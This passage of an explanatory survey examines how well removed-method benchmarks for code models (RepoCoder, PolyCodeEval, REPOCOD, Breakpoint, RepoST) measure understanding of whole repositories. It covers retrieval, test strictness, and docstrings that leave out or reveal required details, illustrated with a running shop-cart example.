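5. Search again, and have the model write a new answer. Repeat steps 4 and 5 if desired.

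In symbols, if $X$ is the unfinished code, $C$ the collection of pieces, $R$ the search and $M$ the model, then the answer in round $i$ is

$$\hat{Y}^{\,i} = M\big(R(C, X, \hat{Y}^{\,i-1}),\, X\big)$$

The first round has no draft, so the search uses $X$ alone. To compare a query with a piece of code, RepoCoder treats each as a set of tokens and calculates the Jaccard index, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

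$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In the shop example, even a wrong draft can help the search. Suppose, to keep the sets small, that the first query is only the signature and docstring of `total`, and that a token is any word or number, ignoring capitals. The query has 17 different tokens and `apply_discount` has 18, with 5 in common, so the index is 5/30, or 0.17. The model has not seen the helper, so it writes the draft that gives every member a discount. This draft contains `subtotal`, `if` and `for`, which also occur in `apply_discount`. With the draft added, the query has 24 different tokens and shares 8 with the helper, so the index rises to 8/34, or 0.24. The helper is now more likely to appear in the search results, where the model can find the 5,000-cent threshold.

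GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 23.3% of the 373 functions in RepoEval when given only the unfinished code from the target file. One round of searching the repository raised this to 38.3%, and a second round, using the model's draft as the query, raised it to 42.6%. Third and fourth rounds brought no further gain. Searching with the first lines of the real solution also gave 42.6%, so on this benchmark the model's drafts were as useful for searching as the correct code.

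RepoCoder works less well on projects with little repeated code, because it finds little similar code in them. It also doesn't always beat the simplest option, which is to give the model the target method's file. On MRG-Bench, DeepSeek-Coder-33B scored 18.1% with RepoCoder and 22.2% with that file.

### Newer results in five languages

The most recent results come from PolyCodeEval, where GPT-5.4 got its best score with RepoCoder as the search step. Yang and colleagues compared RepoCoder with a "direct" setting, in which the model sees the function's signature, a description and some information about its inputs and outputs, but no code from the project. The target functions average 28.8 lines.

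Yang and colleagues also recorded how many answers *built*, meaning that the project still compiled with the new code in place.

| Language | Tasks | Solved, direct | Solved, RepoCoder | Built, direct | Built, RepoCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 252 | 42.5% | 42.1% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| Java | 234 | 33.3% | 65.4% | 45.3% | 76.5% |
| Go | 464 | 46.6% | 72.2% | 62.7% | 95.5% |
| C++ | 836 | 52.4% | 78.5% | 56.0% | 81.7% |
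| JavaScript | 538 | 55.0% | 77.3% | 79.9% | 91.1% |
| All | 2,324 | 48.8% | 71.7% | 63.5% | 85.4% |

In Java, Go and C++, most of the improvement seems to come from more answers building successfully. Compilers for these languages reject code that uses a nonexistent function or type, and a model that has never seen the project has to guess these names. In C++, 94% of the direct answers that built also passed all their tests, so the main obstacle was fitting the code into the project, and the retrieved code helped with that.

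Python shows no such gain with GPT-5.4, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 26.2% to 35.7% on the same tasks with RepoCoder. The Python result does not justify concluding that context is unimportant in Python, because it comes from 252 tasks in 13 projects, and REPOCOD's results, all for Python, show a large benefit from context. The overall figure also depends heavily on C++, which makes up 36% of the tasks. If each language counted equally, the scores would be 46.0% and 67.1%.

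Retrieval costs more because the model reads more text and writes several versions. GPT-5.4 used about ten times as many tokens with RepoCoder as without it, which raised the cost per task from 2 cents to about 16. Newer and more complicated search methods did not do better. HCP, which trims the retrieved code before it goes to the model, reached 68.9% for less than half the cost of RepoCoder. AlignCoder reached only 50.3%.

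Yang and colleagues separately tested how much models benefit from related functions in the same file. They had models write the same 1,891 functions both individually, from a description, and as part of a larger task of writing all the main functions in a file. For the larger task, they extracted each function and tested it on its own in the original project. GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 50.1% to 55.0% when it wrote the functions together, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 40.2% to 51.6%. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

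This test probably understates how much a real file helps. The model received the file's outline and a description of each function, but it had to write most of the neighbouring functions itself, so it could not copy from the developers' versions.

### Where the gap from HumanEval comes from

REPOCOD's figures allow a rough division of the gap for the models of 2024:

| Tasks | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
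| REPOCOD, GPT-4o without context | 11.3% |
| REPOCOD, GPT-4o with embedding search | 27.0% |
| The same, only tasks of up to about 232 tokens | between 38% and 45% |
| HumanEval, best models | about 90% |

The first and last rows differ by 79 percentage points. Context accounts for about 16 of those points, or a fifth, and leaving out the longest two-fifths of the tasks removes another 11 to 18. Neither accounts for the remaining 45 to 52 points, which are more than half of the gap.

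The division is approximate. The searches missed most dependencies, so better-chosen context would increase the share attributed to context, but even the ideal search added less than 2 points. These figures also understate length's share, because many of the shorter REPOCOD tasks are probably still longer than the average HumanEval solution of 7.8 lines.

RepoExec helps to separate these causes. Its reference implementations average only 78 tokens, and the model gets all their direct dependencies, yet GPT-4o solved no more than 38% of the tasks. Long answers and missing definitions therefore can't explain most of the failures. The most likely remaining causes are stricter tests and incomplete descriptions. RepoExec has about 99 tests per task, many more than HumanEval, and an answer must pass all of them.

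A failed REPOCOD task shows how this happens. The scikit-learn function `_set_order` changes how the computer stores a table of training data `X` and a list of target values `y`. Its docstring lists three settings, `None`, `'C'` and `'F'`, and describes `y` as an ordinary array. The reference implementation raises an error for any other setting, and also accepts `y` in a compressed format for data that is mostly zeros. GPT-4o's answer omitted both behaviors, which the docstring doesn't mention. GPT-4o also made a plain mistake, treating `None` like `'F'` for ordinary arrays. The task is self-contained, so GPT-4o wasn't missing any definition from elsewhere in the project.

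Partly correct answers are common in PolyCodeEval too. When GPT-5.4 used RepoCoder in Python, the answers that built passed 85% of their tests on average, but only 56% of those answers passed every test.

For newer models, context may account for a larger share of the gap. RepoCoder raised GPT-5.4's score on PolyCodeEval by 22.9 points, which is 56% of the distance from its direct score to 90% and 45% of the distance to a perfect score. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to say why. GPT-5.4 may be better at using the context it is given. But PolyCodeEval also has many tasks in compiled languages, where a wrong name stops the code from compiling, and its task descriptions were written by a model that had seen the reference implementation.

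Some of the gap may come from memorisation rather than the difficulty of repository-level tasks. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so the 90% may include memorised answers. In the MRG-Bench paper, a test of GPT-4o for memorised answers flagged 41.5% of HumanEval's problems and 7.2% of MRG-Bench's.

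## Whether rewriting one method shows understanding of the whole project

A model that correctly rewrites a removed method must have understood something. Whether it has understood the whole project depends on what "understanding a project" means and on what other ways it could have got the method right.

### Four kinds of knowledge

*Code-QA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about existing code, uses "code understanding" for several abilities. They include working out what a function returns, finding the code behind a feature and following a program's flow from one module to another. For removed-method tasks, it helps to keep four kinds of knowledge apart:

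| Knowledge | A question about the shop that would test it | Does rewriting `total` require it? |
|---|---|---|
| What a method should do | What does a member pay for goods worth 6,000 cents? | Yes, at least for the cases in the tests |
| Which parts of the project it needs | Where is the discount rule, and how does other code call it? | Usually, unless the model copies or guesses |
| What a change does elsewhere | If `total` returned euros instead of cents, what else would go wrong? | Hardly, because the model writes only one body |
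| How the project is organised | In which file should a developer put a new student discount? | No, because the developers have already organised it |

A person can know what a method should do, where it is in the code, or what depends on it without knowing the other two. A shop's sales manager may know the discount rule exactly without having seen the code. A programmer on their first day can find `apply_discount` with a text search without knowing that the receipts depend on `total`.

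### The argument from a pass to understanding

The argument that a high score shows understanding of whole projects has four premises:

1. The model's code passes the relevant tests.
2. Code that passes the relevant tests does what the method should do.
3. A model can write such code only if it knows how the method works together with the rest of the project.
4. A model that knows this about a benchmark's target methods understands the projects they come from.

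The benchmark measures whether the code passes its tests. If the tests are weak, code can pass and still be wrong. Code with the `> 5000` mistake, for example, passes both of the shop's tests. Even perfect tests would not show whether writing the code required the right knowledge.

This seems obvious because it is nearly true of people. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why it may not be true of models. They define an *interpretation* of a concept as a function $f$ that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A *keystone* is a smallest possible set of questions $S$ for which

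$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*$$

A person who correctly answers every question in $S$ understands the concept. Exams can be short because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. But if models can also misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, a model may correctly answer every question in $S$ and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*.

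"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but after a correct definition they failed to produce an example 40% of the time. None of the concepts came from programming, and newer models may do better, so these percentages do not carry over to code. The reasoning still applies to code, where anyone who treats a passing method as a sign of understanding has to rule out ways of passing that a programmer would not have, such as remembering the original code from training.

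The last premise, that rewriting single methods shows understanding of the whole project, is weak because most methods use little of their project. Even in REPOCOD, most reference implementations use at most two of the project's own functions. A model could know everything needed to write those methods without learning what the rest of the project is for.

### A copied method and an unstated rule

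Suppose that the shop also keeps a record of finished orders, and that `Order` has a method very like the missing one:

```python
# shop/order.py
class Order:
    def total(self):
        """Return the amount paid, in cents."""
        subtotal = sum(price * quantity for price, quantity in self.items)
        return pricing.apply_discount(subtotal, self.member)
```

A search tool puts this method into the prompt. The model copies its two lines into `Cart.total`, and both tests pass. If the prompt did not include `pricing.py`, the model could not determine what a member pays for goods worth 4,999 cents, even though its code returns the right amount.

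Copying is legitimate here, and a sensible developer would probably do the same. The model had to recognise that `Order` and `Cart` store their items in the same way, so the pass shows that it can recognise and reuse relevant code. The pass is not evidence that the model knows the discount rule or what depends on `total`.

RepoCoder relies on repeated code, and projects differ in how much they contain. Zhang and colleagues found that its effect varied widely between the six projects in the function part of RepoEval. After two rounds of searching, GPT-3.5-Turbo's pass rate rose from 9.5% to 38.1% in the project redframes, but only from 31.8% to 36.4% in omnivore. Duplication may explain some of this difference, but omnivore has only 22 tasks, and its gain was a single extra pass.

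Now suppose a different model can answer all four questions in the table above and writes a `total` that calculates every amount correctly. The developers' version also raised an error if a quantity was negative. The docstring does not mention this error, but one of the tests checks for it, so the model fails the task.

A failure counts against a model's understanding of the project only if the model could have found the missing detail there. If the shop's other methods all reject negative quantities, a model that understood the project would have expected the error. If nothing in the project points to that rule, understanding the project would not have helped.

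A pass is evidence that a model understands the project, and it is stronger evidence when a model without that understanding would rarely pass. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model that understands the project passes 80% of tasks. If a near-identical method exists, a model that only copies might pass 60%, so the model that understands is only about 1.3 times as likely to pass. If no such method exists, copying might work 10% of the time, which makes the model that understands 8 times as likely to pass. Benchmark builders could make their scores more informative by reporting these two groups of tasks separately.

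### What the model does not have to work out

A removed-method task sets the method's location, signature and helper code before the model starts, so it does not test whether the model could find the right place in the code or design the project.

The model's answer must work with the code that calls the method. If `make_receipt` divided the total by 100 to print it in euros, it would crash when given the text "54.00", and the receipt test would fail. But the docstring already asks for an amount in cents, so a model can usually avoid this mistake without seeing `make_receipt`.

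### Breakpoint: deleted functions and hidden faults

*Breakpoint* (Hariharan, Girit and colleagues, 2025) compares tasks that tell the model where the broken code is with tasks that don't. The benchmark is meant to separate the skill of writing one function from what the paper calls system-level reasoning, the ability to diagnose problems and coordinate changes across connected code. Its 930 tasks come from 30 Python repositories, each with at least 1,000 stars and a test suite that finishes within a minute. Each task makes at least five tests fail.

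Models work on Breakpoint as agents that can search the code and read files, usually up to 16 times per task. They can submit up to four attempts and see the test errors after each. Success on Breakpoint is therefore easier to achieve than success under pass@1.

In *remove mode*, which is the removed-method task, the agent receives the signature and documentation of a deleted function and may change only that function. In *discovery mode*, another model, o4-mini, has put a subtle bug into a function, and the agent learns which tests fail but not which function contains the bug. A repair counts only if the agent changes the damaged function, so an agent that worked around a faulty `apply_discount` by changing `total` would fail. The hardest tasks have bugs in several functions at once, within four calls of each other.

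#### Harmonic centrality

To measure how closely a function is connected to the rest of a project, Hariharan and colleagues draw an arrow from each function to every function it calls. The distance $\text{dist}(g, f)$ is the number of arrows on the shortest path from $g$ to $f$. The *harmonic centrality* of $f$ is

$$H(f) = \sum_{g \neq f} \frac{1}{\text{dist}(g, f)}$$

A function $g$ from which no path leads to $f$ adds zero. Suppose that the shop has two more functions, one that emails a receipt and one that handles the checkout:

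```text
email_receipt --> make_receipt --> total --> apply_discount
                      checkout --> total
```

Two functions call `total` directly and add 1 each. `email_receipt` is two steps away and adds 1/2, so $H(\texttt{total}) = 2.5$.

This formula, from the main text of the paper, counts a function's direct and indirect callers. The appendix defines harmonic centrality the other way round, by the functions that $f$ calls directly or indirectly, and divides the sum by the number of other functions. In the shop, the two versions give almost opposite rankings:

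| Function | Counting callers | Counting called functions |
|---|---|---|
| `total` | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| `apply_discount` | 2.33 | 0 |
| `make_receipt` | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| `checkout` | 0 | 0.38 |
| `email_receipt` | 0 | 0.46 |

The appendix groups harmonic centrality with the measures of outgoing calls, and reports that these correlate more strongly with success than measures of incoming calls. The published results therefore probably use the version that counts called functions. This affects how to interpret them, because rewriting a function that calls many others mainly requires knowledge of the parts it uses, while rewriting one with many callers might require knowledge of how a change affects other code.

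#### Length and centrality in remove mode

For the deleted functions, Hariharan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression. It predicts the odds of success, meaning the chance of success $p$ divided by the chance of failure:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_L L + \beta_C C$$

Here $L$ is the function's number of lines of code and $C$ is its centrality, both measured in standard deviations from the average. An increase of one standard deviation in length lowered the odds of success by about 55%, and the same increase in centrality lowered them by about 20%. If an agent's chance of success were 50%, the increase in length would lower it to 31%, and the increase in centrality would lower it to 44%.

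The effect of centrality is statistically clear, but it added very little to the prediction. The number of lines alone predicts which deleted functions an agent will fail to rewrite almost as well as both measures together. McFadden's $R^2$, which is 0 for a model that ignores both measures and higher for better predictions, was 0.216 with code length alone, 0.183 with centrality alone and 0.221 with both.

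A function's connections to the rest of the project may still matter. Centrality alone predicts success nearly as well as length does, so the two measures must overlap a great deal. Longer functions probably call more of the project, and those calls may account for some of the apparent effect of length.

Two further comparisons suggest that exploring the project helps models solve connected functions. o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, solved longer functions than GPT-4o did, but not more central ones. With 32 tool calls and eight attempts instead of eight calls and two attempts, o4-mini solved functions that were more central but only slightly longer.

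#### Finding the fault

In discovery mode, neither length nor centrality clearly predicted success. When agents found the damaged function, they solved the task 59% to 92% of the time, depending on the model. Finding the function was therefore a large part of the difficulty, and remove mode leaves that part out.

Hidden faults are not necessarily harder overall. Hariharan and colleagues tried four tasks in each mode themselves and solved all eight, in 4 to 30 minutes each. They generally found the single hidden faults easier than the deleted functions, probably in part because most of a damaged function is still there to read.

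When tasks had several faults at once, o4-mini's success rate fell sharply, and it solved none of the tasks with four faults. This does not show that it failed because it misunderstood how the functions affect each other. Success would fall quickly even if each fault were no harder to repair alongside others than alone. An agent with an independent 50% chance of repairing each fault would repair all four only 6% of the time. The result is also for only one model, from 2025, which had the same limit on tool calls however many faults there were.

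### Functions, files and whole repositories

If rewriting single functions showed understanding of a whole project, the same systems should also do well on larger parts of it. PolyCodeEval has tasks of several sizes from the same 58 repositories. These are the best results that Yang and colleagues report:

| Task | Number of tasks | Average length | Best result | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function | 2,324 | 29 lines | 71.7% | GPT-5.4 with RepoCoder |
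| One file | 150 | 898 lines | 76.7% | Codex, an agent, with GPT-5.4 |
| Whole repository, with an outline | 58 | 2,464 lines | 31.0% | Claude Code, an agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Whole repository, from a description | 58 | 2,464 lines | 22.4% | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

The methods differ by level, so these results do not show that files are easier than functions. Yang and colleagues did not try agents on single functions or RepoCoder on files. When they prompted GPT-5.4 directly, it solved 48.8% of the functions and 55.3% of the files. That comparison is still uneven, because the prompt for a file included the file's outline and a description of every function to write. Yang and colleagues also used different tests, grading functions and files with the tests that involve them and whole repositories with tests of outward behaviour.

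The drop in scores from files to whole repositories is better evidence, because the same agents attempted both. Codex solved 76.7% of the files but only 29.3% of the repositories, even with an outline of each repository's folders, files and public interfaces. Claude Code solved 56.7% of the files and 31.0% of the repositories. Writing a file that fits into a finished project is a different achievement from writing the whole project. However, some of the drop comes from strict grading, because one failed test was enough to fail a whole repository. The repositories that Claude Code wrote from an outline and that built successfully passed 92.2% of their tests on average.

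The outline also shows roughly how much a settled design helps. With the outline, Claude Code completed 18 of the 58 repositories instead of 13, and Codex completed 17 instead of 12. But the share of Claude Code's repositories that built fell from 74.1% to 62.1%, probably because its code had to fit a structure someone else had chosen. A model that rewrites one method is also helped by an existing design and has to fit its code to it, but on a much smaller scale.

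### Asking about the project directly

Removed-method tasks barely test whether a model understands how a project is organised, so other researchers test this with questions. *RepoProbe* (2026) takes its questions from developers' discussions on GitHub. *SWE Atlas* (2026) includes questions a developer might ask on joining a project, for example about its architecture, and the agent can run the program to find the answer.

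*RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow what a project's code does. In one task, the model has to fill in a hidden expected value in a test, such as the 5400 in `assert cart.total() == 5400`. In the other, it has to name all the project files that a test runs, which for the shop's test are `cart.py` and `pricing.py`. With only relevant files in the prompt, the best model on the first task predicted 69.1% of the values, while the best model on the second named exactly the right files for only 21.3% of the tests. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can predict the right output without fully understanding which code produced it, or understand which code produced it and still predict the wrong output. The 21.3% may be too low, because the prompts seem to have contained only some of the files that the tests run.

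The models in RepoReasoner had no tools. Li, Su and Lyu (2026), in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, set a similar task for agents that could read and search the whole project but not run it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 67.0% of the hidden values and GPT-5.2 predicted 56.9%. Errors were more common when the answer depended on more separate inputs, although the correlation was weak. In one task, the right answer was a list of paths through a network, each with at most two steps. The agent worked out the network and its paths correctly but did not apply the limit, so it included paths with three and four steps.

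*Gistify! Codebase-Level Understanding via Runtime Execution* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets a task that consists entirely of copying code. An agent receives a project and a command, such as one that runs a single test. It must write one short file that produces the same output, using only code from the project. For the shop's large-order test, the file would need `Cart`, `apply_discount` and the test, but not the receipts or the login. The agent has to work out which code the test uses, so finding a similar method elsewhere in the project doesn't make the task easier.

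The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 in GitHub Copilot, succeeded on 61.3% of these tasks. Success was 21% on a harder set of tests, those that call the most functions or run code from the most files, compared with 43% on a normal mix of tests from the same projects. So connections between parts of a project seem to matter more when an agent has to trace them than when it has to fill in one deleted function.

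Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel's *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents' accuracy on artificial coding tasks stayed nearly perfect as the tasks grew, because the agents could do much of the work with tools such as text search. Accuracy fell when they had to analyse how the logic of two classes differed. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of issue-fixing tasks, the number of times an agent used tools to read and analyse code predicted its success better than the number of lines edited. In Breakpoint's remove mode, by contrast, the number of lines was the best predictor. This is probably because an agent fixing an issue first has to find and understand the code it will change, whereas an agent in remove mode already knows which function to write.

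## Documentation as the statement of what the method must do

Developers write a docstring for people who will call the method. Those people need to know what to pass in and what the method returns, and if the docstring is unclear, they can read the code or ask a colleague. A model that has to rewrite the method usually can't do either, so it has to treat the docstring as a complete specification, although the author probably never meant it to be one.

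### An error missing from the docstring

Here are the code and one of the tests for the version of the shop in which `total` rejects negative quantities:

```python
def total(self):
    """Return the amount to pay, in cents, after the
    10% member discount where it applies."""
    if any(quantity < 0 for price, quantity in self.items):
        raise ValueError("negative quantity")
    subtotal = sum(price * quantity for price, quantity in self.items)
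    return pricing.apply_discount(subtotal, self.member)

def test_negative_quantity():
    cart = Cart()
    cart.add(2000, -1)
    with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="negative quantity"):
        cart.total()
```

The test passes only if `total` raises a `ValueError`, Python's usual error for an unacceptable value, with a message that contains the words "negative quantity". The docstring covers neither the error nor its wording, so a careful programmer who had only the docstring could handle a quantity of −1 in several ways:

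| What the new code does | Test |
|---|---|
| Returns −2000, treating the item as a refund | fail |
| Raises `RuntimeError("negative quantity")` | fail |
| Raises `ValueError("quantity must not be negative")` | fail |
| Raises `ValueError("negative quantity in cart")` | pass |

The programmer whose answer passed was lucky with the word order.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes tests like this with two terms from an OpenAI audit. A *narrow* test requires one particular way of doing something, and a *wide* test checks for behaviour that the task description does not include. The shop's test is wide because it requires an error at all, and narrow because it requires certain words in the message. The builders could solve both problems by adding a line about the error to the docstring. If they instead deleted the `match` condition from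 the test, it would accept any `ValueError` but still reject the refund.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a bug report in SWE-bench Verified about a Django form field for dates that crashed when someone submitted an extremely large year. The person who reported the bug asked only for the crash to stop, but the code must return exactly "0-0-0" to pass the test. A repair that returned the submitted values would fail, although the field already does that with other invalid dates. Studying the surrounding code could therefore lead a programmer to write a repair that fails the test.

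An incomplete description causes a false fail only if a test checks the missing detail. *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents, had underspecified prompts. In the two tasks it examined closely, every attempt passed the official tests because those tests did not check the missing details. Such false fails are probably more likely in benchmarks that compare new code with the original, such as R2E and RepoST. If a test input includes a negative quantity, for example, the new code must handle it as the original does, even if the documentation does not mention it.

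### Three remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to use only methods that already have long docstrings, as REPOCOD does. This keeps the developers' own text but excludes most small helpers, and a long docstring can still be incomplete. For example, the docstring for scikit-learn's `_set_order` omitted the error raised for unknown settings.

Li and colleagues judged the original comments too vague for DevEval and had developers write new requirements. These average 91.5 tokens, compared with 41.5 for the descriptions in CoderEval. Even with the extra detail, GPT-4 still needed the project's code for many tasks. It solved 17.4% of them from the signature and requirement alone, and 53.0% when it also saw the code around the target method.

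The main drawback of this approach is the labour it requires. At DevEval's rate of 14 minutes per function, documenting the 3,539 methods in the Django suite's training and test sets would take more than 800 hours. Shibaev and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write the documentation instead, following a fixed pattern: one or two sentences on what the method does, one on its inputs, and one on what it returns, with a description of expected failures such as errors. The pattern therefore requires the kind of detail missing from the shop's docstring. Where developers had left comments, they merged them into the new text.

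For the 78% of test methods with no original documentation, the docstring DeepSeek-R1 generated from the code is the only description of the task. If the code contains a bug, the docstring may present the bug as intended behaviour, and a model that follows the docstring will reproduce it. The generated docstrings average 237 characters and the median method has only four lines, so some docstrings may be longer than the code they describe.

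PolyCodeEval's descriptions also come from a model that had seen the reference implementations. This makes a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions practical, but the model may include part of the answer in a description.

### How a description can reveal the answer

Here are three possible docstrings for `total`:

```text
Original:
  Return the amount to pay, in cents, after the 10% member
  discount where it applies.

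Behaviour:
  Return the amount to pay, in cents. Members get 10% off if
  their items cost 5000 cents or more. Raise
  ValueError("negative quantity") if any quantity is below zero.

Steps:
  Raise ValueError("negative quantity") if any quantity is below
  zero. Otherwise add up price times quantity for all items, pass
  the sum and self.member to pricing.apply_discount, and return
  the result.
```

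The "steps" docstring restates the reference implementation in English, so a model only has to translate it into Python. The "behaviour" docstring contains nothing about how to write the code, and most developers would probably consider it the best of the three. But it weakens a benchmark meant to test whether models can use a project's code, because the model no longer needs to find the 5,000-cent threshold in `pricing.py` and could pass by writing the rule directly into `total`.

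This might partly explain why RepoCoder's search results did not help GPT-5.4 with PolyCodeEval's Python tasks. The descriptions may already have contained much of what the search found, but that would not explain why the search helped so much in the other four languages.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines the same problem in benchmarks that ask agents to add features or fix issues. The builders of these benchmarks often add hints taken from the reference solution, so that agents do not fail just because they chose a different name from the one in the tests. One task, for Ansible, a tool for managing computers, requires a function that picks a suitable language setting. A minimal hint gives the function's name, file and signature. The full hint is thirteen times as long and adds the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. A language model that had seen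 the reference solution wrote this extra text.

On 68 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 10.3% without hints, 29.4% with names, locations and signatures, and 72.1% when the hints also described what the code should do. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated how much of the solution each kind of hint disclosed. On average, it gave names and signatures 0, one-sentence descriptions 1.09, and longer descriptions of behaviour 1.81.

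The rise to 72.1% is less reliable than it looks. In another comparison in the same paper, DeepSeek V4 Flash received the same kinds of information in a different layout and solved only 27.9% of the same tasks, slightly fewer than with names, locations and signatures alone. GPT-5.6 Luna solved fewer tasks with the descriptions (57.4%) than without them (73.5%). Each model tried each task only once per setting. Descriptions written from the answer can clearly contain much of it, but how much a model benefits seems to depend on the model and the layout.

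Human writers can also reveal too much. People wrote the requirements in SWE-bench Pro, and the audit behind *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that the overly long ones often transcribed the reference solution. The auditors listed 22 of the 731 tasks as revealing details of the solution or the tests. They repaired 18 and discarded four.

One safeguard is to have reviewers check for missing or excessive detail. For *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), three models from different developers judged whether each specification gave a competent engineer all the necessary public behaviour without dictating the internal design. The reviewers could see the tests but not the reference solution, and the builders accepted a specification only if all three approved it. The paper acknowledges that the specifications are not independent of the tests, because both the writers and the reviewers had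 seen them. In the shop example, a writer who had seen the tests would mention negative quantities but might omit a case that no test covers. The docstring would then show the model which special cases affect the score.

### RepoST's experiment with docstrings

Xie and colleagues directly measured how documentation affects performance on removed-method tasks. They took the functions in RepoST's evaluation set that already had docstrings and tested two models on them with no docstring, with the developers' docstring, and with a docstring that GPT-4o had written after reading the function and its dependencies. The models also saw the project code that each function depends on.

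| Docstring | Average length | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 37.28% | 39.55% |
| Written by developers | 37 tokens | 38.98% | 42.37% |
| Written by GPT-4o | 131 tokens | 55.93% | 61.02% |

The percentages are out of 177 functions. GPT-4o solved five more functions with the developers' docstrings than with none, a difference that may be due to chance. It solved another 33 with the generated docstrings. GPT-4o-mini with the generated docstrings also did much better than GPT-4o with the developers' docstrings, so better documentation helped more than a better model on these tasks.

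Xie and colleagues suggest that developers' docstrings vary widely in quality and that some contain little information. This fits their trial with computer-science students, who failed some tasks because they could not tell what the function was supposed to do. If they are right, the generated docstrings helped by supplying missing requirements. However, GPT-4o had the original code as input when it wrote them, so they may also describe the steps of the solution.

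The experiment cannot separate these two effects. Researchers could separate them by marking each sentence of the generated docstrings as describing behaviour or implementation, deleting the sentences about implementation, and running the models again. If the scores stayed near 60%, the developers' docstrings had probably been too vague. If they fell back towards 40%, the longer docstrings had mostly helped by revealing the implementation.

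### Gaps that the signature closes

The best estimates of how often tests require unstated details come from issue-fixing benchmarks. Aggarwal and Hu had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests without the reference solution. The models had to imagine several competent developers each writing a correct repair, and to judge whether all of these repairs would pass. They used a scale from 1 to 4:

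- **1 or 2:** every reasonable repair would pass.
- **3:** the tests insist on one valid choice among several, such as an exact message, an order or a particular value.
- **4:** the tests depend on how the developers wrote the repair, for example on a new name that the description never mentions or on a special return value.

Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task as *overspecified* if both models gave it at least a 3. Among tasks that human reviewers or earlier results had already classified, this procedure flagged 89% of the overspecified ones and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. On average, the 30 best systems on Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

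The flagged tasks might have been harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for those tasks and then regraded 2,186 failed answers. Of these, 61% passed. Some were probably wrong answers that passed only because the tests were looser, since 29% of failed answers also passed when the researchers forced the same loosening on tasks that neither model had flagged.

The unstated detail can be as small as one space. In a SWE-bench Pro task that OpenAI examined, the example in the prompt began with one space, but the hidden tests required two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of that benchmark in July 2026 after finding many overly strict tests and incomplete prompts.

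A removed-method task closes some of these gaps automatically, because the builders keep the file and the signature:

| Detail that a test may require | Example from the shop | Does the model receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| The method's name and location | `total`, in `shop/cart.py` | Yes |
| The names and order of its inputs | `price, quantity=1` for `add` | Yes |
| The type of value it returns | 5400 or "54.00" | Only if the signature, docstring or other code shows it |
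| A field that the original body sets | `cart.last_total` | Only if the docstring or other code shows it |
| The response to unusual inputs | An error for negative quantities | Only if the docstring or similar code covers it |
| Exact wording, spacing or order | "negative quantity" | Rarely |

The signature prevents many failures. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents extend a program in stages without seeing the tests. Of 1,304 failed stages, about 140 (11%) failed because the tests could not compile with the agent's code, which used, for example, a different name or input type. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* uses 68 SWE-bench Pro tasks in which the code and its tests share a newly introduced name. Giving GPT-5.6 Luna the names, locations and signatures raised the share of tasks it solved from 55.9% to 73.5%. A removed-method task always includes this information for its target method.

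Most of the other gaps probably remain, because a signature seldom specifies exact messages, orders or values. Of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, 78 of 117 in Verified and 143 of 258 in Pro received a 3, the score for gaps of this kind. Some of the tasks with a 4 would also stay unfair, such as those that require a special return value. Removed-method benchmarks may still have fewer gaps than these figures imply, because people who write docstrings usually know the finished method, while people who report bugs write before the fix exists.

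### Removed methods as a test of documentation

A score on a removed-method task depends on both the model and the documentation. Benchmarks normally give every model the same documentation and compare the models. *Remember Your Trace* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the models the same and compares documentation from different sources.

Researchers evaluated MemDocAgent, an agent that writes documentation for a whole project, using 564 test cases from 20 DevEval projects. They had GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite removed functions from only the signature and the documentation. They call the result the documentation's *information sufficiency*. If the code fails, the documentation may have left out something a programmer would need.

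The average pass@1 was 46.1% with documentation that MemDocAgent had written using the model Qwen3-Coder. MemDocAgent normally checks each new description for contradictions with the descriptions of related code. When Bae and colleagues turned this check off, the score fell to 28.2%. In every setting, the score rose when the models received descriptions of the surrounding folder and the whole project in addition to the function's own description, even though they saw none of the project's other code.

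Generated documentation sometimes scored higher than the human-written descriptions from DevEval. Bae and colleagues attribute this to length, because people write short summaries and the automated systems write much more. A higher score does not mean the text is better for human readers. Documentation that repeated the deleted code line by line would score close to 100%, but would be little use to a developer who only wants to know how to call the function.

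## What passing the tests shows and what it leaves out

An answer counts as correct if it passes the tests, regardless of what the docstring contains. Passing shows only that the project behaved as the tests require on the inputs tested.

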